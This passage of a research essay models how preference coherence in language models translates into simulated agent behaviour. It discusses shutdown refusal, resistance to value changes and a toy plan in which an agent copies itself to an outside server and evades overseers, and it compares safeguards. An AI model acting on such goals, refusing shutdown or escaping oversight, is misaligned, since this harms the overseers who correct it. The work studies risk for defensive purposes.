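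Estimating precision directly is better still, because some consistency scores can't be converted to it. Buchanan and Foster estimated precision for 12 models. The highest value, 1.482 per percentage point of return for Gemma 4 31B, is nearly 40 times the lowest, 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B. Yet the Llama model has the higher transitivity score (0.994 against 0.968), because that score depends only on which option each model favours after a correction for position, not on how often a sampled answer would go the other way. The conversion is valid only for scores based on cycles among single sampled choices.

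### A bias towards the first option

An agent with a single λ makes the same kind of error everywhere, which is to pick the worse option now and then when the gap is small. Models have more structured inconsistencies. Many favour an option because of its place in the list, and the natural way to represent this is an extra term:

log-odds of choosing the first option = λ(u₁ − u₂) + α.

Wang and colleagues fitted a term of this kind for each of their 20 models. A researcher can also estimate it from a single pair of options by asking about them in both orders. Suppose a model picks the piano over the bicycle 90% of the time when the piano comes first and 60% of the time when it comes second. The log-odds for the piano are 2.20 and 0.41. Their average, 1.30, is the part due to utility, and half their difference, 0.90, is α. Without the order bias, the model would pick the piano 79% of the time.

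Leaving out α makes the agent look noisier than it is. When options are listed in random order, an agent with λd = 3 and α = 2 produces cycles in 2.6% of triples, compared with 0.45% without the bias. A researcher who attributed all the cycles to noise would set λd to about 2.0. An agent with that setting would pick the better of two neighbouring options about 89% of the time in either order, whereas the biased agent picks it 99% of the time when it comes first and 73% when it comes second. The two agents will therefore behave very differently if a rival or an overseer in the simulation decides how to present the options.

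A constant α may be too simple. If Qwen 3 14B's bias between identical portfolios applied equally to every pair, it would outweigh an advantage of about 12 percentage points of return, but Buchanan and Foster report such biases only for identical or nearly identical portfolios. A more realistic agent would have a bias that shrinks as the utility gap grows. To estimate how fast it shrinks, the researcher needs close and distant pairs, each in both orders.

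### Several rankings

If a model holds several rankings, as some of the tests of strong transitivity suggest, the simulated agent needs several utility functions. The agent draws function k with probability wₖ and then chooses by the logistic rule:

P(x over y) = Σ wₖ/(1 + exp(−λ(uₖ(x) − uₖ(y)))).

Changing the stakes can show whether a model has noisy preferences or switches between different rankings. Suppose a model refuses a shutdown request in 10% of survey answers. If the cause is noise around one utility function, doubling the utility gap between accepting and refusing cuts refusals to about 1.2%. If the model instead switches between rankings, follows each one exactly, and 10% of the time uses one that puts refusal first, it will still refuse 10% of the time however large the gap becomes. Both agents fit the original survey equally well, so the survey has to include versions of the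 request with higher and lower stakes to tell them apart.

Over ten requests, an agent that draws a new ranking each time has a 65% chance of refusing at least once. An agent that draws one ranking for the whole task has a 10% chance of refusing all ten and otherwise refuses none. A simulation of oversight could lead to opposite conclusions about these agents, because repeating a refused request eventually gets the first agent to comply but has no effect on the second.

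### Dependence on context

Wording that has nothing to do with the outcomes can also shift a model's choices. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), every model tested was more likely to choose a premium option when the prompt contained a cue about pleasure than when it contained one about practical use, and on average models were more than twice as likely to do so. Describing the purchase as a special treat instead of a normal purchase raised premium choices by 248%, while paying with a gift card instead of a checking account raised them by only 36%. Most of the gap came from practical cues, which moved models away from a default that leaned towards the premium option.

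Averaging over contexts hides this pattern. If a model picks the premium option 30% of the time in one context and 60% in another, its overall rate is 45%, and a single λ would make the simulated agent almost indifferent. A better design adds a context term to the utility:

u(x, s) = u₀(x) + b(s) × f(x),

where s is the context, f(x) records whether option x has the relevant feature, and b(s) is the weight that the context gives to that feature. In this example, b differs between the two contexts by about 1.25 when λ is 1. The simulation then needs a rule for how contexts arise, because an agent whose context changes at random behaves differently from one whose context a rival chooses.

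The set of available options is also a context. When Buchanan and Foster added an inferior third portfolio, Gemma 4 31B scored worst at keeping the other two options' odds unchanged (0.122) and Llama 3.1 8B scored best (0.920). Those scores correspond to log-odds shifts of roughly 2.7 and 0.16. Dividing each shift by the model's own precision reverses the order, giving about 1.8 percentage points of return for Gemma and 4.1 for Llama. This is a rough calculation from average scores, but it shows that context effects should enter the agent's utilities before λ is applied.

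### What the agent wants and how far ahead it plans

Two agents with the same λ and exactly opposite utilities have the same cycle rate, so we can't infer an agent's goals from a projection of its coherence. In Buchanan and Foster's portfolio test, Ministral 3 8B was nearly four times as averse to risk as Qwen 3 8B, although both made transitive choices in more than 95% of the scored triples.

There is some evidence about models' goals, which can change with capability separately from coherence. Mazeika and colleagues rated their outcomes by how much power each would give an AI and compared the ratings with models' utilities. More capable models were more averse to outcomes involving coercive power. Models' utilities were moderately aligned with non-coercive power, with no trend across capability. Mazeika and colleagues also tested how models valued futures in which their preference between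 two outcomes had reversed. More capable models disfavoured reversals of their strong preferences more. Mazeika and colleagues stress that this doesn't show that models actively resist having their values changed. Still, for a simulation of shutdown or retraining, these results are more relevant to the agent's utility function than any coherence score is.

Capability also changed what models preferred when they had to do the work. Wang and colleagues let models choose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors. Models picked the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, and this gap widened with capability. The correlation was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason and 0.58 among the nine that ran without reasoning, though the latter is not statistically significant.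 A simulated agent with no aversion to tedium would not reproduce this behaviour, even if its λ were projected perfectly.

Planning needs a separate setting, because a question about two finished outcomes doesn't require planning. This setting also interacts with λ. If one course of action earns an agent 1 point more per step than another, indefinitely, its total advantage is 10 points with a discount factor of 0.9 and 100 points with a discount factor of 0.99. An agent with λ = 0.1 per point chooses the better course 73% of the time in the first case and 99.995% in the second. A researcher who lengthens the agent's planning horizon without rescaling λ therefore also makes the agent much more precise.

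### Do measured preferences predict behaviour?

So far the conversion has assumed that a model acts on the preferences it expresses in a survey. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with open-ended questions, such as which painting from a Boston museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option to which they had assigned the highest utility just over 60% of the time. Noise alone could explain why the rate wasn't higher, since an agent choosing among many evenly spaced options picks the best one 60% of the time when λd is about 0.9. The questions were also hypothetical, so the test did not observe models acting on their preferences.

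*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) studied actions that affect users more directly. It measured five leading models' preferences among 72 entities that a person might donate to. In separate conversations, the models then gave advice or did tasks involving the same entities, without being told to act on their preferences.

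When a simulated user asked which of two entities should receive a donation, the models' advice closely matched their own preferences (rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98). Models also refused more often to give advice about entities they liked less (0.57 to 0.83). The prompt acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have made models more likely to use their own preferences.

By contrast, task performance did not consistently follow the models' preferences. The researchers told models that correct answers on BoolQ, the reading test, would earn money for a particular entity. Two models did slightly better for entities they preferred, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no significant relationship. In one of the two models that improved, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred entities to 89.5% for the most preferred. On two sets of longer tasks, one for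 general assistants and one in cybersecurity, the researchers found no effect in any model. Those tests covered only ten entities per model, so they could have missed a small effect. The researchers also kept reasoning to a minimum, so models might still act on their preferences after deliberating.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) reported a larger test of effort, with a similar result. Seven models chose between outcomes such as saving the lives of different groups of people. Utilities fitted to these choices predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944, so the preferences were highly coherent by the usual measure. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. The prompt said that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a stated outcome, which came from either the top or the bottom third of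 that model's own ranking. Three AI judges compared the work written for top-third outcomes with the work written for bottom-third outcomes, without seeing the outcomes.

Work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. Larger utility gaps didn't produce one, and neither did letting models reason before writing their essays.

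Zhou and Ackerman also tested telling models directly how important it was to do well. The resulting work won 76.8% of comparisons, with a reliable effect in 25 of the 28 combinations. On a log-odds scale, even the top of the confidence interval for the effect of preferred outcomes is only about an eighth of the effect of this instruction. The small effect of preferred outcomes therefore can't be explained by models already doing their best or by judges being unable to detect better work.

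Models did worse work when success would fund something harmful, so consequences had some effect. But the researchers chose causes that post-training had probably taught models to avoid, so the drop in quality may reflect safety training rather than the measured utilities. They also did not test the most capable models, and a model may not believe that a sponsor exists.

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in the other direction in *Value Leakage*. They asked models to rate 100 leisure activities and later, in a new conversation, to pick one of two activities at random for a group of friends. For GPT-5.5, the correlation between an activity's rating and how often the model picked it was 0.82. Giving the model a clock it could use as a source of random numbers reduced the correlation to 0.53. The model often decided what the number meant only after seeing it. A coin-flip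 tool, which leaves little room for interpretation, reduced the correlation to 0.14.

Betley and colleagues also found, in an exploratory experiment, that models worked harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. This conflicts with the null results on effort, though the recipient was part of the task rather than a distant reward for it. The activity ratings may partly reflect what a model thinks is good for the user, since they were highly correlated with ratings of user benefit. Two Claude models showed no bias at their highest reasoning setting.

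### Choices are better evidence than self-reports

If preferences affect a decision, a researcher still has to find out which ones. Asking the model is unreliable. Yamin and colleagues gave four models medical cases in which they could diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision. They asked each model for the probability of illness, then worked out what relative penalties for a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral would best explain its decisions. They also asked each model to state these penalties.

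The stated costs matched 24% to 60% of the models' decisions, compared with 61% to 82% for the fitted costs. The fitted costs should have some advantage, because the researchers chose them to explain the same decisions. Some models also deferred in almost every case, and a cost function can easily match that policy without revealing much about the model's trade-offs. Still, the gap is large enough to rule out self-reports as a source of utilities for a simulated agent.

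The fitted costs changed with the prompt. When the researchers included the true probability of illness, models deferred less, as if deferring had become more costly. The fitted costs then matched 90% to 99% of decisions. An agent's utilities should therefore come from prompts that contain the same information the agent will have in the simulation.

Yamin and colleagues also told the models which costs to use. The models' fitted costs usually moved towards the specified ones, but GPT-5's moved away in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning, so a simulated agent that always adopts the objective it receives would be too obedient.

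### A setting for how much preferences count

These results suggest giving the agent one more setting. Let r(a) be how well action a carries out the agent's instructions, and u(a) how much the agent prefers its outcome according to the survey. The agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to

exp(λ[r(a) + k × u(a)]),

where k is the weight of the agent's own preferences. At k = 0, the agent only follows instructions, with some noise. A conventional simulation of a misaligned maximizer leaves out r and makes λ very large.

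A small positive k would explain most of the evidence. When a user asks for advice on a subjective question, the instructions favour neither answer, so r is equal for both and even a weak preference determines the choice. The same is true when a user asks for a random choice, unless a coin flip makes one answer clearly correct. When the instructions ask for good work, r is higher for good work regardless of the reward, so the preference has little effect.

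Suppose λ = 10, k = 0.1 and the agent's utility for one action is 1 higher than for another. If the instructions are neutral, the agent takes its preferred action 73% of the time. If the instructions favour the other action by 0.5, it takes its preferred action less than 2% of the time. Different instructions can therefore make the same agent look strongly driven by its preferences in one experiment and indifferent to them in another.

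No study has estimated k for decisions about shutdown, oversight or resources, and the value for donation advice may not apply to them. A researcher could measure k by giving models real tasks in which their instructions conflict with a measured preference, and varying how clear the instructions are. The level of clarity at which a model switches from following its preference to following its instructions would give k. Repeating the test on models of different capability would show whether k changes with capability. If it rises, an agent built from a projected λ and today's k would be too compliant.

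## How much does forecast uncertainty change what a simulation concludes?

The illustrative forecast for a future model's cycle rate ranged from 0.01% to 1%. The simulated agent looks consistent at both ends, picking the better of two neighbouring options 99.3% of the time at 0.01% and 92.9% at 1%. The difference rarely matters in a simulation of a single choice, but over a long plan it can determine whether the agent usually succeeds or almost never does.

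### A plan with 50 steps

Suppose an agent completes a harmful plan, such as copying itself to an outside server, only if it chooses the option that serves the plan at each of 50 steps. If that option's utility is higher than the alternative's by d at every step, the agent chooses it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−λd)). The probability of completing the plan is this value raised to the 50th power. If d is also the gap between neighbouring options in the preference test, we can calculate a completion rate from each forecast cycle rate.

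| Cycle rate | λd | Right choice at each step | Completes the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.6 | 92.9% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 3.8 | 97.8% | 32% |
| 0.01% | 4.9 | 99.3% | 70% |

When the cycle rate c is small, the chance of a wrong choice at each step is about √(c/2), and the completion rate for n steps is roughly exp(−n√(c/2)).

The completion rate changes most when cycle rates are too low for the preference test to tell apart. A fall in the cycle rate from 12.7% to 2.8% is easy to measure, but it raises the completion rate only from almost zero to 0.2%. The completion rate passes 50% when the cycle rate is 0.038%, at which Wang and colleagues' 2,400 Quora triples would contain about one cycle. For a 500-step plan, the completion rate reaches 50% at one cycle in about 260,000 triples.

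*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same arithmetic to argue that tests of single steps can make progress look slower than it is. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it can complete about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps half the time. The three cycle rates in the table give about 9, 31 and 98 steps.

### Are errors independent?

The toy simulation assumes that errors are independent, that the agent never recovers from a mistake, and that every step has the same stakes. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), which measured how often language-model agents succeeded at tasks of increasing length, gives some support for the first assumption. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, the best-fitting curve was the geometric decline that a constant error rate would produce. In the other eight, success followed a threshold or cliff pattern, and strong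 models stayed almost perfect up to a critical length.

Sinha and colleagues found that earlier errors can also make later ones more likely. The models they tested looked up one number per turn in a list and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models were close to perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, the chance would have been 86%. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the earlier turns, accuracy at turn 100 fell, and using a larger model didn't prevent this. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, so a constant error rate may suit a simulated agent that reasons.

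In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that an agent has the same risk of failure for each minute a human would need for the task. An agent would then succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as those it completes half the time. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the evaluation organization METR, found that the tasks agents complete 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those they complete half the time. Success therefore declines more gradually with length than it would if the risk were constant, which might mean that agents become more reliable as a task goes on.

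Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that such curves can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. For example, an agent with a 1% error rate per step on half of its plans and 5% on the other half would complete 34% of plans on average, about the same as the agent with a cycle rate of 0.1%. If it tried each plan twice, it would succeed both times in 19% of cases, while an agent with a 34% chance on every plan would do so in 12%. Repeated runs can therefore help distinguish between the explanations. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs had unanimous results, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent.

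The distinction matters if the simulated agent can retry a plan. With ten attempts at one plan, the agent whose plans differ in difficulty succeeds at least once in 78% of cases, compared with 98% for the agent with the same chance of success on every plan.

### Correcting mistakes

If the agent corrects a share r of its mistakes before they ruin the plan, the chance of a fatal error at each step falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r).

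| Cycle rate | Corrects none | Corrects 50% | Corrects 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 16% | 70% |
| 0.1% | 32% | 57% | 89% |
| 0.01% | 70% | 84% | 97% |

An agent that corrects nine in ten mistakes does as well at a cycle rate of 1% as an agent that corrects none does at 0.01%. So r, the share of mistakes corrected, can change the result as much as the full forecast range, and it hasn't been measured. METR compared transcripts of failed runs and found that later models adapted to mistakes much better than GPT-4, which tended to repeat unsuccessful actions. A simulation without recovery may therefore underestimate future agents. But r also depends on the environment, because an agent can rewrite faulty code but can't undo an action that has already alerted an overseer.

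Unequal stakes have the opposite effect. If the utility gap is only a quarter as large at five of the 50 steps, the completion rate of the agent with a 0.01% cycle rate and no corrections drops from 70% to 20%. A few close decisions can matter more than dozens of easy ones, and they are not visible in the average utility gap.

### Carrying the forecast through the simulation

The simplest way to use a forecast is to put its central value into the simulation. Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, a 2001 paper on fitting simulations to data, criticize this practice because it treats an estimate as if it were known. The alternative is to carry the whole forecast through:

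1. Draw a cycle rate from the forecast and convert it into a choice precision.
2. Run the simulation many times with that agent and record how often it completes the plan.
3. Repeat with new draws and report the spread of completion rates.

Suppose the forecast in the toy model is a bell curve on a log scale, with 95% of its probability between 0.01% and 1%. If the agent can't correct mistakes, the median completion rate is 32% and the mean is 33%. Half of the draws give a rate between 19% and 47%, and 95% give one between 3% and 70%.

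For a plan of 200 steps, the forecast's central value gives a completion rate of 1.1%, while the average over the whole forecast is about 4%. A researcher who used only the central value would underestimate the risk by a factor of nearly four, because most of the average comes from the minority of draws in which the agent is unusually consistent.

Each simulated system should keep the same cycle rate for the whole run. If the software drew a new rate at every step, high and low values would average out, and every system would complete the 50-step plan about 26% of the time. The report would then show no spread in completion rates between systems, even though the forecast was just as uncertain.

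The researcher also has to separate uncertainty about the agent from luck within a run, as the method in *Efficient computation of Sobol' indices for stochastic models* (2016) does. With only one run per draw, each result is either success or failure, and about 85% of the variance comes from luck. The forecast would then look unimportant, even though it determines how often the agent succeeds.

### Which input matters most?

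Variance-based sensitivity analysis divides the variance of a simulation's output among its inputs. Its basic measure, the first-order Sobol' index, is

S = Var(E[Y | X])/Var(Y),

where Y is the output, X is one input, and E[Y | X] is the average output when that input has a given value. *Parametric Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) describes the index as the reduction in variance to expect from fixing that input.

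For example, if the nine cases in the previous table are equally likely, their completion rates have a variance of 989 squared percentage points. The average completion rates for the three cycle rates are 30%, 60% and 83%. The variance of these averages is 484, so the cycle rate accounts for 49% of the total. The averages for the three correction rates are 35%, 52% and 85%, so the correction rate accounts for 44%. The remaining 7% comes from their interaction, since corrections help most when the cycle rate is high. Measuring how often agents correct mistakes would therefore be almost as useful as a perfect forecast of the cycle rate.

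These shares depend on the ranges the researcher chose. Without the column for agents that correct 90% of mistakes, the cycle rate's share rises from 49% to 90%. A small share may mean only that the researcher tried a narrow range.

The calculation also assumes that the inputs vary independently, but more capable models may be both more consistent and better at correcting mistakes. If consistency and error correction always improved together, the only possible completion rates would be 3%, 57% and 97%, and the variance would be 50% larger. *Sensitivity Analysis of Decision Rules in an Agent-Based Agro-Ecological Model* (2026) notes that another measure, Shapley effects, can divide variance among dependent inputs. It also warns that variance-based methods are inadequate for models with optional, hierarchical operations. A simulated agent can have settings of this kind, such as how long a ranking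 lasts, which matters only if the agent has more than one ranking.

Sensitivity analysis can also require a lot of computing. *Advances in Surrogate Modeling for Biological Agent-Based Simulations* (2025) reports that one analysis of two to four parameters in a COVID-19 model needed more than 10,000 simulations. The toy model can easily be run that many times, but doing so would take a lot of computing if every agent were a language model. In *Which Sensitivity Analysis Method Should I Use for My Agent-Based Model?*, ten Broeke, van Voorn and Ligtenberg (2016) compared several methods and found that none gave a complete picture. They recommend starting by varying one input at a time, which also helps show how the simulation produces its results.

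### What a prediction interval leaves out

The completion rate is uncertain because of sampling error in the scores, the choice of curve, the choice of measure, and the mismatch between the simulated agent and any real system. A prediction interval covers only the sampling error and the scatter of individual models around the trend. In the toy example, those two sources give a completion rate from 3% to 70%.

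A researcher can also include uncertainty about the choice of curve by fitting several curves and drawing one at random before each simulation. The six curves compared earlier gave forecasts of the cycle rate between 0.03% and 0.32%, which correspond to completion rates between 54% and 13%. This range is narrower than the one from the prediction interval.

METR met a similar problem when it estimated time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the estimates became more sensitive to modelling choices as the test saturated. For Claude Opus 4.6, then the top performer, reasonable fitting methods gave horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5. Uncertainty about which tasks to include had a larger effect, often a factor of two in each direction. Forecasts diverge even further,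 and in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss shows four curves that fit METR's data equally well but give very different forecasts.

The choice of measure can change the result much more, because the precision that a cycle rate implies depends on how the test's options are spaced. With a cycle rate of 0.1% and a utility gap of 0.1 at each step of the plan, the three sets of options compared earlier give completion rates of almost zero (widely spaced), 32% (closely spaced) and 95% (drawn at random). The forecast and its interval are the same in all three cases. The interval covers only new scores on the same test, so its width doesn't depend on whether the test is relevant to long plans.

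Mismatch between the simulated agent and a real system is an example of model discrepancy, which Kennedy and O'Hagan define as the difference between the real process's true average and the model's output when its inputs have their true values (quoted in UQ4Covid's *Uncertainty quantification (UQ) glossary*). This error would remain even if choice precision were forecast perfectly.

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) illustrate the problem using a machine that turns effort into work. Without friction, work would equal 0.65 times effort, but friction wastes more of the effort as effort increases. The analyst fits a straight line that ignores friction. O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, reports that 11 observations with effort between 0.1 and 4 give a slope of 0.562 with a standard error of 0.029. With 91 observations, the slope is 0.571 and the standard error is 0.012, so more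 data make the analyst more confident in a wrong value. At an effort of 6, the line fitted to 91 observations predicts 3.43 units of work with a standard error of about 0.07, but the machine produces 3.00.

The same can happen to a simulated agent. Suppose a real system's error rate is 0.2% at the first step and rises by 0.2 percentage points with each further step, because the situation gets harder to follow. It will complete a ten-step plan 90% of the time. A researcher who fits a constant error rate to many such runs will predict a 57% completion rate for 50 steps, but the true rate is 7%. More ten-step tests will only narrow the interval around 57%.

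Adding a flexible correction term to a simulation helps within the range of the data. Beyond that range, the data do little to constrain the correction, and many combinations of parameter and correction fit equally well. Li and Xiong (2026) show in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* that extrapolation can succeed when the analyst restricts the correction, for example by fixing its average over part of the range. They used this method to predict how mirrors for chip-making machines behave at temperatures far above those in the data. Engineers can check such a restriction against physics and later measurements. For an AI system that doesn't exist yet, the restriction would have to come from expert judgement. The *Discussion* in the documentation for mogp-emulator, a statistical software package, recommends relying on such judgement when there are few observations.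 The results should show the experts' disagreement as separate scenarios.

### Running the simulation without a forecast

Decision researchers speak of deep uncertainty when nobody knows which model or probabilities are right, or when the people involved can't agree on them. One response is robust decision making, which grew out of work at the RAND Corporation. Analysts run a model under a wide range of assumptions, look for the conditions under which a policy fails, and prefer policies that perform acceptably under most of the assumptions.

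The simplest version for a coherence simulation is to run it over the whole range of choice precision, from random choice to perfect maximization. This requires no assumption about trends, so it is the better method when little trend data exist, as with exploitability. It works especially well for comparing safeguards. Suppose one safeguard doubles the number of steps in the harmful plan, and another prevents the agent from correcting its mistakes. The table compares the two for an agent that would otherwise correct 90% of its mistakes.

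| Cycle rate | No safeguard | Twice as many steps | No corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70% | 49% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 89% | 80% | 32% |
| 0.01% | 97% | 93% | 70% |

At every cycle rate, doubling the number of steps works better if the agent corrects fewer than about half of its mistakes, and preventing corrections works better otherwise. The choice between the safeguards therefore depends on the correction rate and hardly at all on the coherence forecast, even though the forecast strongly affects how dangerous the agent is.

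If the simulation must support a yes-or-no conclusion, the researcher can look for the threshold at which the answer changes. For example, the conclusion that the 50-step plan usually fails holds for an agent that corrects none of its mistakes as long as the cycle rate is above 0.038%. The threshold rises to 0.15% for an agent that corrects half of its mistakes and 3.7% for one that corrects 90%. Readers can see from a threshold what they would have to believe to reject the conclusion, and it remains useful when new models change the forecast. Researchers can also use it to work out how precise a preference test needs to be. With several uncertain inputs, the threshold becomes a boundary in several dimensions, which is harder to find and explain.

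Another option is to use current language models as the simulated agents. The simulation then includes their position biases, reactions to context, correlated errors and attempts at recovery directly, without converting a score into parameters. For systems already in use or about to be released, this will often be better than a projection because it removes much of the mismatch between the simulated agent and the real system.

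But simulation results can depend on trivial details, as *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows. In one experiment, language models played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Every model received the same description of a strategic, payoff-maximizing player, formatted as prose, a bulleted list or a table. Changing the format moved GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points and another model's by 1 point.

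Ye and colleagues discuss simulations of people, where an effect of formatting is plainly an artefact. In a simulation of AI systems, some of that sensitivity is a real property of the agent that a coded maximizer would lack. The researcher still has to run the simulation with several formats and several models before drawing a conclusion. Simulations with current models also can't show what happens at a level of coherence that none of those models has reached. A partial remedy is to run successive generations of models through the same simulation and project the completion rate itself. The researcher then doesn't need to convert a preference score, but still has to choose which curve to fit.

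A projection estimates how likely each part of the range is, which a threshold alone can't do. Combined with the thresholds above, the illustrative forecast gives a 20% chance that the future model would usually complete the plan if it corrects none of its mistakes, 64% if it corrects half, and more than 99% if it corrects 90%. Someone deciding how much to spend on a safeguard may need these probabilities. They are no more reliable than the measure and the simulated agent used to calculate them, so the researcher should report them alongside the thresholds.

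Sometimes the forecast makes no difference to the conclusion. An agent that can't correct mistakes completes a 500-step plan at most 3% of the time at any cycle rate from 0.01% to 1%. In that case, the researcher would learn more by measuring how often real agents recover from their mistakes than by making the coherence forecast more precise.
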